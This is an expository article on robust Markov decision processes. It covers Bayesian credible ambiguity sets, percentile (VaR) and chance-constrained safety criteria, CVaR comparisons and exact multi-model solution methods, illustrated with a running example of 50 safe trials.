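# Bayesian credible ambiguity sets and percentile criteria for safety in robust Markov decision processes

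## A safety claim about a system whose transition probabilities are estimated

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step the system is in a state, a decision-maker picks an action, and the system moves to its next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Textbook problems give these transition probabilities, but in medicine, agriculture or robotics people have to estimate them from records that are often short. A policy that looks safe in the estimated model may therefore be unsafe in the real system.

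Robust MDPs deal with uncertainty about transition probabilities by choosing the policy that does best under the worst case in a set of candidate probabilities, called the ambiguity set. In the Bayesian approach, the analyst builds this set by putting a prior distribution on the unknown probabilities, updating it with the data, and taking a credible region, which is a set that contains a stated share (say 95%) of the posterior probability. The analyst can then state a level of return, or a limit on risk, that holds with at least that probability. The people who make such statements and the people who have to accept them need to agree on what the 95% refers to, which statisticians interpret in two quite different ways.

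### Return, risk and the growth of small errors

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes an MDP as $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,r,P,p_0)$, where $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal A$ are finite sets of states and actions, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for each transition, $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $p_0$ is a distribution over starting states. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions that may depend on the entire history and may randomise. A stationary deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, which makes it the easiest kind to implement.

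The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$\rho(\pi,P)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for a system that starts in state $s$.

A safety requirement often concerns an event instead of a sum of rewards: the system must not reach an unsafe state, or must do so only rarely. The same machinery covers this case. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, obtain the probability of reaching a target set by dropping the rewards and the discount and fixing the value of every target state at 1. If the target is the set of unsafe states, the probability $h(s)$ of ever reaching it from another state $s$ satisfies

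$$h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')\,h(s').$$

Small errors in $P$ can cause large errors in these quantities. Suppose a policy has an estimated probability of 0.001 of entering an unsafe state at each step, and the true probability is 0.01. These differ by less than one percentage point, but over 100 steps the estimated model gives a 9.5% chance of an unsafe event and the true model gives 63%.

Discounted returns behave similarly. If every one-step expectation is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the errors add up to at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 times $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 times at $\gamma=0.99$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ also appears in the main bound of *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021), where it multiplies the width of the ambiguity set to bound how much guaranteed return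 a robust plan can lose. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) is motivated by the same practical problem, that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate.

### Planning against a set of models

Write $\mathcal P$ for the ambiguity set. A robust MDP asks for the policy that solves

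$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \rho(\pi,P).$$

The literature usually describes this as a game in which the decision-maker picks a policy and an adversary called "nature" picks the transition probabilities.

How hard the game is to solve depends on whether the worst case for one state and action restricts the worst case for another. If it doesn't, the ambiguity set is called rectangular, and it is a product of separate sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, one for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that has three unknown probabilities. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 regardless of the others, the set is rectangular. If the probability under one action must be exactly twice the probability under another action in the same state, only the states are independent of each other, and the set is called s-rectangular. If a probability in a different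 state must match as well, the states are not independent either.

Restricting the sets to rectangular ones makes computation much easier. Suilen and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, with the result that, for non-rectangular sets, even finding the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard. For convex rectangular sets it takes polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that, in full generality, only the two rectangular forms let a planner solve the problem state by state.

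Rectangular ambiguity sets give pessimistic bounds. For example, a robot might move on a floor of unknown friction, where low friction makes one manoeuvre dangerous and high friction makes another dangerous. A rectangular set combines both dangers in a single worst case, although no real floor has both. The resulting bound is lower than necessary but still valid.

The product structure also lets the adversary use different probabilities each time the system returns to the same state, whereas in most applications the true probabilities are unknown but constant. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that this adds no pessimism for a stationary policy, because the worst case over changing probabilities equals the worst case over constant ones.

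With a rectangular set, planning reduces to repeating one calculation, the robust Bellman update. It takes a current guess $v$ of the value of each state and returns a better one:

$$(\widehat T v)(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\big(r_{s,a}+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\big).$$

Here $p^{\top}v$ is the expected value of the next state when $p$ is the vector of transition probabilities. For each action, the planner finds the worst $p$ in that action's set, then picks the action whose worst case is best. Iyengar showed that each update multiplies the distance between any two guesses at the value function by at most $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single robust value function $\hat v$, whatever the first guess.

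A single update, worked by hand, shows how this affects a decision. In this invented example, a state has three possible successors with current values 10, 6 and 0, and the last is unsafe. Both available actions earn a reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Each action's set contains every probability vector within an $L_1$ distance $d$ of its estimate, where the $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Suilen and colleagues find the worst member of such a set by adding $d/2$ to the probability of the lowest-valued successor and subtracting the same amount from the highest-valued one, moving to the next-highest if the first reaches zero. Action A has little data, so its $d$ is large, while action B has plenty of data and a small $d$.

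| Action | Estimated probabilities of the successors worth 10, 6, 0 | $d$ | Worst probabilities in the set | Ordinary update | Robust update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 8.65 | 7.75 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 8.20 | 8.02 |

The robust value of action A is $1+0.9\,(0.60\times10+0.25\times6+0.15\times0)=7.75$. A planner who trusts the estimates takes A, but a robust planner takes B, and the state's new value is 8.02.

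### Why it is enough that the set contains the truth

Call the true transition probabilities $P^\star$. If $P^\star$ lies in $\mathcal P$, then for any policy

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P)\ \le\ \rho(\pi,P^\star),$$

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. The robust return is therefore a lower bound on the true return. For the chance of reaching an unsafe state the direction flips, and the maximum over the set is an upper bound on the true chance. If $P^\star$ lies in the set only with probability $1-\delta$, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, which Behzadian and colleagues state as a theorem that covers non-rectangular sets too. The letter $\delta$ stands throughout for the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05.

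The inequality holds for all policies at once. This matters because a planner chooses the policy after seeing the data, and tends to choose one that looks better in the data than it is. A bound that held with 95% probability for each policy separately could fail much more often for the chosen policy. Containment prevents this because the bound holds for every policy whenever the set contains the true transition probabilities.

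Containment is sufficient, but it isn't necessary. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a weaker condition that a planner can check one state at a time. For a policy $\pi$ with robust value function $\hat v^\pi$, it is enough that

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^{\top}\hat v^{\pi}\ \le\ (p^\star_{s,a})^{\top}\hat v^{\pi}$$

in every state $s$, with $a=\pi(s)$. To see why, note that $\hat v^\pi$ equals its own robust update, so under this condition it is no larger than its update under the true probabilities. Ordinary updates preserve order (larger values in, larger values out), so applying the true update again and again can only raise the result, and the sequence ends at the true value function. Hence $\hat v^\pi\le v^\pi$ in every state. The condition involves a single value function, whereas containment protects against all of them, and that gap is what allows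 smaller sets with the same guarantee.

### What the 95% refers to

Nobody can be certain that a set built from finite data contains $P^\star$, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic, and something in it has to be random. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) explain in *The Bayesian Way* that frequentist methods treat the unknown parameters as fixed and interpret probability as a long-run frequency, while Bayesian methods also give the parameters a distribution and interpret probability as a degree of belief.

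Petrik and Russell define the Bayesian guarantee for MDPs. They call an estimate $\tilde\rho(\pi)$ of a policy's return *safe* with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$\mathbb P_{P^\star}\big[\tilde\rho(\pi)\le\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ \big|\ D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The probability is conditional on the dataset $D$, so $D$ is fixed. The true model $P^\star$ is random and follows the posterior distribution. Maximizing the safe estimate over policies gives the percentile criterion.

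Behzadian and colleagues write the frequentist guarantee as a property of two algorithms, $F$, which turns a dataset into a policy, and $G$, which turns the same dataset into a claimed return:

$$\mathbb P_{D\sim P^\star}\big[\rho(F(D),P^\star)\ge G(D)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Now $P^\star$ is one fixed, unknown model, and the random object is the dataset that it happened to generate.

Suppose an analyst reports "with 95% confidence" that a policy returns at least 12. Under the Bayesian definition, this means that, given these records and this prior, the probability is at least 95% that the policy's true return is 12 or more. Most people probably understand the claim this way, but it is only as good as the prior. Under the frequentist definition, it means that, whatever the true model is, the analyst's method would overstate the return of the policy it chooses for at most 5% of the datasets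 that model could have produced. This guarantee needs no prior, but it doesn't give a probability that this policy's return is at least 12. The present dataset may be one of those for which the method overstates the return, and the analyst can't tell from the guarantee whether it is.

Which of them a user should want depends on the user's position.

 

A regulator who sees claims from many developers may care most about how often such claims are false. If every developer's method meets the frequentist guarantee at 95%, then on average at most 5% of all the claims are false, and the regulator need not trust anyone's prior. This limit does not apply to the accepted claims alone. If the regulator accepts only high claimed returns, overstated claims are more likely to pass, and the false share of accepted claims can be far above 5%. The Bayesian statement is more useful to an operator with one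 system, one dataset and solid background knowledge. Behzadian and colleagues note that without good priors, a frequentist guarantee may need an excessive amount of data before it becomes useful.

A credible region contains $P^\star$ with posterior probability $1-\delta$, while a confidence region comes from a procedure that captures the fixed $P^\star$ in a fraction $1-\delta$ of repeated datasets. Planning applies the same robust Bellman update to either region, and the containment argument gives the corresponding guarantee. The founding papers took the frequentist approach. Iyengar built his sets from approximate confidence regions, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem derived theirs from an observation history. Petrik and Russell, writing in 2019, knew of no earlier in-depth study of credible regions as ambiguity sets for MDPs.

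### Fifty trials without an unsafe outcome

The smallest case that raises all of these questions has one state, one action and two outcomes, safe and unsafe. The action leads to the unsafe outcome with unknown probability $\theta$. Operators have tried the action 50 times without seeing an unsafe outcome. What may they claim about $\theta$?

Observing no incidents in 50 independent trials of an action does not justify claiming that its risk is zero, although an ordinary MDP would have this observed frequency as its transition probability. An action with a risk of 1 in 100 gets through 50 such trials without incident about 61% of the time.

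A robust MDP doesn't automatically avoid the mistake. One of Iyengar's sets contains all probability vectors within a given relative entropy of the estimate, and relative entropy is infinite for any vector that gives positive probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero. If the set were built around the raw frequencies in this example, it would therefore exclude every positive risk, at any confidence level. In some experiments, Petrik and Russell assumed that transitions missing from the data are impossible, to make their frequentist comparison sets less conservative. Here that assumption would rule out the outcome at issue. An $L_1$ set around the raw frequencies still includes positive risks, as the row for action B shows.

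A defensible claim has the form "$\theta$ is at most $u$", and Bayesian and frequentist analysts choose $u$ differently. A Bayesian analyst chooses a prior for $\theta$ (usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is updated by adding the observed counts to its parameters) and reports a $u$ such that $\theta\le u$ has posterior probability 95%. A frequentist analyst uses a rule that, for every possible $\theta$, gives a $u$ at or above $\theta$ in at least 95% of repeated runs of 50 trials. In both cases, $u$ concerns what happens when someone takes the action and the 95% concerns whether $u$ is correct, so the claim does not mean that the action is "95% safe".

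Both analysts also assume that the 50 outcomes are independent draws from the same $\theta$ that will apply in use. Petrik and Russell's guarantee holds whatever policy collected the data, as long as every recorded next state came from the true transition probabilities. If the trials took place on a dry floor and the robot will work on a wet one, neither value of $u$ applies.

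## Stating the requirement: percentile and chance-constrained criteria

If operators claim that the risk $\theta$ is at most $u$ with 95% probability, further trials would change the 95%, but the risk would remain even if they knew $\theta$ exactly. A safety requirement therefore needs both a limit on the risk and a probability that the true risk is within that limit.

### Two layers of probability

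*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, illustrates the difference between internal and parametric uncertainty with two experiments. The first runs a fixed policy many times in a single MDP. The returns vary because the transitions are random, which the survey calls internal uncertainty. The second draws several MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy many times in each, and compares the average returns. These averages vary because the models differ, which is parametric uncertainty.

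Merging the two layers into one number may be enough for a decision about one use of an action, but it hides how widely the number of failures could vary over many uses. With a uniform prior, 50 safe trials give $\theta$ a posterior mean of 1/52, or about 0.019, which is also the probability that the next use has an unsafe outcome. Suppose that a thousand machines of the same design will each take an action once, and that each has a 2% chance of failure. If the engineers know that the risk is 2%, about 20 machines will fail. If they instead think there is a 2% chance of a design fault that makes every machine fail, and otherwise no risk, then either none or all thousand will fail.

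Repetition averages out internal uncertainty but does not reduce parametric uncertainty. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use this to justify planning that is averse to parametric risk but neutral about random transitions in applications where costs add up over many instances, such as many types of supply item. The justification is weaker for a single machine if one failure would be catastrophic.

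### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, presented a criterion for the second layer. Their longer paper, *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), works out which versions of it a planner can solve. In the notation used so far, the planner picks a policy $\pi$ and a claimed return $y$ together:

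$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb P_{P}\big[\rho(\pi,P)\ge y\ \big|\ D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Fix a policy for a moment. The largest $y$ that satisfies the constraint is the highest level that the return reaches with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. That is the $\delta$-quantile of the return, which finance calls its value at risk (VaR). Choosing the best policy as well therefore gives

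$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\delta}\big[\rho(\pi,P)\ \big|\ D\big].$$

For costs, the direction reverses. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz look for the policy with the smallest budget that covers the expected discounted cost with probability at least $\alpha$. Their $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\delta$.

The parameter $\delta$ sets the degree of caution. At $\delta=0.5$, the planner maximises the median return. As $\delta$ goes to 0, the planner optimises for the worst case over every model that the posterior allows. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls this useless for a Dirichlet posterior, because it allows every probability vector.

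Searching over policies does not weaken the guarantee if the planner uses the exact posterior. The constraint treats the dataset as fixed, so the policy chosen from it is fixed too and satisfies the constraint by construction. The guarantee covers only the return from the initial states. The VaR Bellman operator in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for the value of every state, and therefore yields only a lower bound on the criterion.

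Since $\rho(\pi,P)$ is already an average over everything that can happen within a model, the criterion is risk-neutral about internal uncertainty. A policy that usually does well and occasionally does terribly can score highly if its average is good in nearly all models. One remedy is to apply VaR inside the model, as Xia and Pan (2025) do for a single MDP in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*. Ordinary dynamic programming fails there because quantiles of separate rewards do not add up to the quantile of their sum. Instead, they solve an inner problem that finds the policy with the smallest probability of falling below a given target, and an outer problem that searches for the right target. Over a finite horizon, the inner problem needs an enlarged state. Papers on "VaR" or "quantile" MDPs may take the quantile over outcomes within a model or over models, so a reader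 who wants a guarantee against estimation error has to check which one is meant.

### Putting a limit on harm

For safety, the more natural remedy is to make the harmful event the subject of the requirement. Let $h(\pi,P)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches an unsafe state in model $P$, averaged over the starting states. A chance constraint over models then reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_P\big[\rho(\pi,P)\mid D\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb P_{P}\big[h(\pi,P)\le \eta\ \big|\ D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

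The limit $\eta$ applies to what may happen within a model, and $\delta$ applies to the belief that the limit holds under the true model. If the harm is a matter of degree, such as radiation dose or wear, an expected discounted cost $C(\pi,P)$ and a limit $c$ replace $h$ and $\eta$.

With the uniform prior and 50 safe trials, the 95% bound on $\theta$ is about 0.057. The action would therefore meet a requirement with $\eta=0.06$ and $\delta=0.05$, but not one with $\eta=0.05$ and the same $\delta$, because the posterior probability that $\theta$ is at most 0.05 is only 92.7%. If $\eta$ instead limits the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in ten uses, the 95% bound rises from 5.7% to 44%, so a limit quoted without its period leaves out a large part of the claim.

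A requirement may set limits on both return and harm. If the return is at least $y$ and the harm is at most $\eta$, each with posterior probability 97.5%, then both limits hold with posterior probability at least 95%. This follows from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several limits is violated is at most the sum of their individual violation probabilities.

### Which versions a planner can solve

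In the easiest case the transitions are known and the rewards are uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution. Write $x(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over states and actions, or $x^\top r$. If the rewards have posterior mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the return is Gaussian as well, and its $\delta$-quantile is

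$$x^\top m\;-\;z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma\,x},$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for $\delta=0.05$. The planner maximises the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. The possible vectors $x$ satisfy a set of linear constraints, and for $\delta$ up to one half the expression is concave in $x$. The result is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist.

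Machine maintenance illustrates the penalty. One of Delage and Mannor's problems is when to repair a deteriorating machine whose deterioration probabilities are uncertain, and *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) later reused it as a test set. The trade-off is easier to see with uncertain costs. In an invented version, early repair has an expected total cost of 100 with a posterior standard deviation of 2, and late repair has an expected cost of 95 with a standard deviation of 10. Late repair is cheaper on average, but at $\delta=0.05$ it needs a budget of 111.4, while early repair needs 103.3. The preference switches at $\delta\approx0.27$, and a planner who accepts a larger chance of failure than that repairs late.

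If the two costs are independent, a randomised policy does slightly better than either plan because it hedges between them. A policy whose expected visits are a weighted average of those under early repair (90%) and late repair (10%) needs a budget of 102.9. A maintenance manager might still prefer a plan that doesn't randomise, even though it needs 0.4 more.

Delage and Mannor showed that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions over either rewards or transitions, so we shouldn't expect an algorithm that solves every large instance quickly. The problem can be hard even with an average in place of the quantile. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) recall a proof that finding the best average return over a finite list of models is NP-hard when the policy must be deterministic and depend only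 on the time and current state. In an ordinary MDP, the planner can choose each state's action by looking at the values of the next states. With several models, each next state has a value under each model, and the best compromise between models in one state depends on the compromises made in other states.

Chance constraints are also known to be difficult outside MDPs. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, construct convex problems whose solutions always satisfy the original constraint, though they may be more cautious than necessary. A robust MDP built on a 95% credible region relies on the same principle.

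For Dirichlet posteriors over transitions, Delage and Mannor used an approximation of a different kind. Under a policy $\pi$ the value function is $v=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}r^\pi$, where $P^\pi$ and $r^\pi$ are the transition matrix and expected rewards under that policy. The inverse makes the return a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so the return in the average model differs from the average return. Expanding the inverse around the posterior mean $\hat P^\pi$ corrects for this. First-order errors average out to zero, and the second-order term depends on the posterior covariances:

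$$F(\pi)=p_0^\top\hat v+\gamma^2\,p_0^\top\hat X\hat Q\,\hat v,\qquad \hat X=(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the value function in the mean model, and $\hat Q$ is a matrix computed from $\hat X$ and the covariances. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports that the policy that maximises $F$ is within $O\big(1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}\big)$ of the optimum under the percentile criterion, where $N^*$ is the smallest number of observed transitions for any state-action pair.

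The function $F$ does not contain $\delta$. It approximates the posterior mean return, and maximising it works because, with enough data, the posterior is so narrow that its mean and its quantile nearly coincide. (The $\delta$-quantile of any distribution lies within $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations of the mean, and the standard deviation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.)

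This result is rather limited for a safety analyst. If even one action is untried in any state, $N^*$ is zero and the bound is vacuous. With $N^*=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$ is 0.63, which is then multiplied by an unspecified constant. Making the factor ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. The function is also non-convex, although the survey reports that global optimisation techniques find useful solutions in practice. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz describe the case of independent Dirichlet priors as efficiently solvable, which seems to overstate the result.

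The method is still practical because checking one policy is far easier than finding the best one. An analyst can take the policy that maximises $F$, draw 10,000 models from the posterior, compute the policy's return in each, and report the 5th percentile. The policy may not be optimal, but this percentile is a valid estimate of its VaR.

If that number is too low, more data may help. After the 50 safe trials, 48 more safe trials would lower the 95% bound from 0.057 to 0.03. Delage and Mannor's 2007 paper also proposes a strategy for deciding when actions that reduce the uncertainty are worth taking.

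### Other ways to summarise the same posterior

The percentile is one of several numbers an analyst could take from the posterior. The table applies six criteria to the 50 safe trials with the uniform prior. Since $\theta$ is a risk, a higher number is more pessimistic.

| Criterion | What it computes | Value for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over all models | 0.019 |
| Entropic, $b=50$ | $\frac1b\log\mathbb E[e^{b\theta}\mid D]$ | 0.043 |
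| Soft-robust, equal weights | Half the mean plus half the CVaR | 0.047 |
| 95% percentile (VaR) | Level that $\theta$ exceeds with probability 5% | 0.057 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average risk in the worst 5% of models | 0.075 |
| Full worst case | Highest risk that the posterior allows | 1 |

The mean is the right summary if only the expected number of unsafe outcomes matters. It is a poor limit on the true risk, because $\theta$ exceeds the mean, 0.019, with posterior probability 37%. The full worst case is too conservative. It stays at 1 after any number of safe trials, because the posterior still gives some probability to every interval of risks up to 1.

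The entropic criterion uses an exponential to give worse models more weight. Its parameter $b$ has no interpretation as a probability, and the result depends heavily on it, rising from 0.021 at $b=10$ to 0.175 at $b=100$. A regulator would have trouble explaining why a developer should use one value over another. The soft-robust criterion, in the version shown here, uses a single weight to trade average performance against the tail. It is a reasonable objective for choosing a policy but an awkward safety claim, because its value of 0.047 is neither an expected risk nor a limit that holds with a stated probability.

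CVaR is never below the VaR at the same level, so a policy whose CVaR is under the limit $\eta$ also meets the chance constraint. The converse does not always hold. With a limit of 0.06, for example, an action can meet the percentile criterion but fail the CVaR criterion.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes how Chen and Bowling put most of these criteria into one family. The planner assigns weights to the percentiles of the return and maximises the weighted sum. Equal weights give the mean, all the weight on one percentile gives VaR, equal weights on the worst tail give CVaR, and all the weight on the worst percentile gives the worst case. Within this family they found a tractable group, the $k$-of-$N$ measures, which draw $N$ models from the posterior, keep the $k$ in which the policy does worst, and pick one of those at random. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a game-solving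 algorithm, finds a nearly optimal policy for these measures under very general posteriors. For the 50 safe trials, the 1-of-20 measure gives an average risk of 0.068 and the 5-of-100 measure gives 0.073, close to the CVaR of 0.075. A planner who wants an efficient algorithm for arbitrary posteriors therefore has a reason to optimise an approximation of CVaR instead of the percentile.

### What happens in the excluded models

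The main objection to the percentile is that it does not depend on how bad the excluded models are. Suppose a second action has the same posterior for risks up to 0.057, but the remaining 5% of belief is on a hidden fault that the trials could not have revealed and that makes harm certain. The 95% bound is still 0.057, but the mean risk rises from 0.019 to 0.065, which is above that bound, and the CVaR rises from 0.075 to 1.

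A system can also fail a percentile criterion when each of its components passes. Suppose engineers assign each of two components an independent 4% probability of a fatal fault. Each component passes at the 95% level with a risk of zero, but the whole system fails because the probability of at least one fault is 7.8%. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of the total loss never exceeds the sum of the components' CVaRs. To certify components by percentile, engineers first have to divide $\delta$ among them.

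Percentile criteria still have a reasonable defense, since many requirements are already thresholds. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz also point out that quantiles are easy to interpret and match service-level requirements. A relief agency, for example, can act on the statement "this budget is enough with 95% probability".

Another reply is that the posterior is often least trustworthy in the tail. CVaR reflects the hidden fault only if the analyst has included it in the model. Otherwise, CVaR stays at 0.075 and the percentile at 0.057, and both are about equally wrong. This is a good reason not to expect too much of CVaR, but it hardly justifies ignoring the bad models that the analyst did think of.

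An analyst can also report bounds at several levels. For the 50 safe trials, the bounds are 0.057 at 95%, 0.086 at 99% and 0.127 at 99.9%, so the tail falls off quickly. Reporting the 99% level would also have revealed the hidden fault. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) build a planning method on a similar idea, using nested parameter sets, each with its own confidence level.

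Because a probability of harm cannot exceed 1, the percentile also caps the mean. If $\theta$ is at most 0.057 with probability 95%, the mean risk is at most $0.95\times0.057+0.05\times1\approx0.104$. The second term equals $\delta$, so this bound cannot fall below 0.05, however small $\eta$ is. A chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$ therefore cannot guarantee an organisation that the overall chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. For harms of that kind a percentile on its own is hard to defend, and the mean and the CVaR are easy to report next to it.

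### Exact solutions for a finite list of models

A planner can replace the posterior with a finite list of models, for instance 100 draws from it, and solve the percentile problem exactly for that list. Steimle and colleagues call this structure a multi-model MDP. The models share states and actions, but each model $m$ has its own rewards $r^m$, transition probabilities $P^m$ and weight $w_m$. The weights sum to 1.

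The standard tool is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A binary variable $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ equals 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. Continuous variables $v^m_t(s)$ hold the value of each state in each model, and the constraints

$$v^m_t(s)\ \le\ r^m(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P^m(s,a,s')\,v^m_{t+1}(s')+B\big(1-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)$$

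connect the two. If the policy takes action $a$, the last term vanishes and the value cannot exceed what that action earns. For every other action, the large constant $B$ makes the constraint harmless. The same binary variables appear in the constraints of all models, which forces one policy on all of them.

For a percentile, the planner adds a binary variable $z_m$ for each model, with $z_m=1$ if the guarantee may fail there. Writing $\rho^m$ for the return in model $m$, the program maximises $y$ subject to

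$$y\ \le\ \rho^m+B\,z_m\quad\text{for every }m,\qquad \sum_m w_m z_m\ \le\ \delta .$$

With 100 equally weighted models and $\delta=0.05$, the solver may exclude five. For a fixed policy, these are the five models under which the policy performs worst, but the worst five differ between policies, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five models from 100.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz develop this approach for infinite-horizon MDPs and give relaxations and heuristics that bound the optimum from below and above. They apply it to stocks of perishable relief items during a slow-onset disaster such as a famine or war, where demand, donations and shelf life are all uncertain. A major advantage of using a list of models is that costs and transition probabilities may depend on one another in any way, unlike in the tractable cases of Delage and Mannor. For the robot on a floor of unknown friction,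 each model on the list has a single friction value, which avoids the pessimism of a rectangular set.

In *Solving Uncertain MDPs with Objectives that are Separable over Instantiations*, Adulyasak, Varakantham and colleagues fix a target return and maximise the share of models in which the policy reaches it, whereas a percentile criterion fixes the probability and maximises the return. Their objective is a sum with one term per model, so only the requirement that all models use the same policy keeps the problem from splitting into separate MDPs. Their algorithm replaces this requirement with penalties for differences between the models' policies. It solves each model separately, adjusts the penalties and repeats. Every round yields an upper and a lower bound on the optimum, so a planner who stops early knows how far from optimal the policy can be. The test problems are small disaster-rescue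 grids, such as 4 by 5 cells with a horizon of ten steps, in which debris in one place makes debris nearby more likely.

A percentile criterion can set its target as a fixed percentage of the best return achievable in each model. This would be a mistake for safety, because in a model where every policy is dangerous, the least dangerous one would still score 100%. Safety needs an absolute target that is the same in every model.

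The large constants $B$ weaken the bounds that mixed-integer solvers rely on, which has limited exact solutions to small MDPs. Steimle and colleagues avoid these constants with a branch-and-bound method that searches over policies directly. It fixes the actions in some states and optimizes the rest separately for each model, which gives an optimistic bound. If the bound is below the value of a policy already found, the method discards the branch. In tests based on machine maintenance, it clearly outperformed the mixed-integer program and solved previously intractable instances. The tests also show that considering several models tends to matter more as their parameters vary more, and that planning with the average model may be close to optimal when the models are much alike.

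All these methods are exact for the listed models, which are only a sample from the posterior. The solver picks the policy and the claimed return to fit those 100 models, so a guarantee that holds in 95 of them may hold for a smaller share of the posterior. An analyst should test the chosen policy on fresh draws. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of a 5% failure share is about 0.2 percentage points. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports that Bertuccelli and co-authors found that it takes a very large number of random draws to represent a posterior adequately. They instead place a small set of models at regular distances around the posterior mean and plan for the worst of these.

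### Planning that takes later learning into account

The exact methods commit to one policy at the start. With several possible models, though, the best policy may depend on the history, because past transitions carry information about which model is true. Steimle and colleagues leave such policies aside as harder to implement. A Bayesian risk MDP brings them back by making the posterior part of the state. If $\mu$ is the current posterior and $\mu'$ the posterior after one more transition, the value function satisfies

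$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_a\ \mathcal R_{P\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(s,a,\cdot)}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\big]\Big).$$

The inner expectation handles internal uncertainty, and the risk measure $\mathcal R$, for example VaR or CVaR, handles parametric uncertainty. The planner applies $\mathcal R$ again at every step. If $\mathcal R$ is the mean, this is ordinary Bayesian planning. Unlike with a fixed policy, the planner can be cautious now and bolder once the data justify it. However, the state space must contain every posterior the system might reach.

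Work on such recursions continues, mostly for risk within a model. Delage's publication list includes *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2025), a working draft on dynamic programming for VaR MDPs in continuous spaces, and two papers on CVaR at a 2026 machine-learning conference.

Applying VaR at every step can overstate or understate the VaR of the whole. Suppose a route consists of ten different actions, each taken once and each with its own record of 50 safe trials. Adding the ten 95% bounds gives 0.57 expected unsafe outcomes. This is too pessimistic, because all ten risks are unlikely to be high together, and the 95% percentile of the total is only about 0.30. The recursion is too optimistic for the two components that each have a 4% chance of a fatal fault. When they are used one after the other, each contributes a 95% VaR of zero, so the recursion gives a total of zero even though the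 system has a 7.8% chance of containing a fault. A planner who wants a percentile guarantee for the whole system from step-by-step calculations has to use a smaller $\delta$ at each step, such as 2.5% per component in this example, which would count both faults.

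## Building a credible ambiguity set from a Dirichlet posterior

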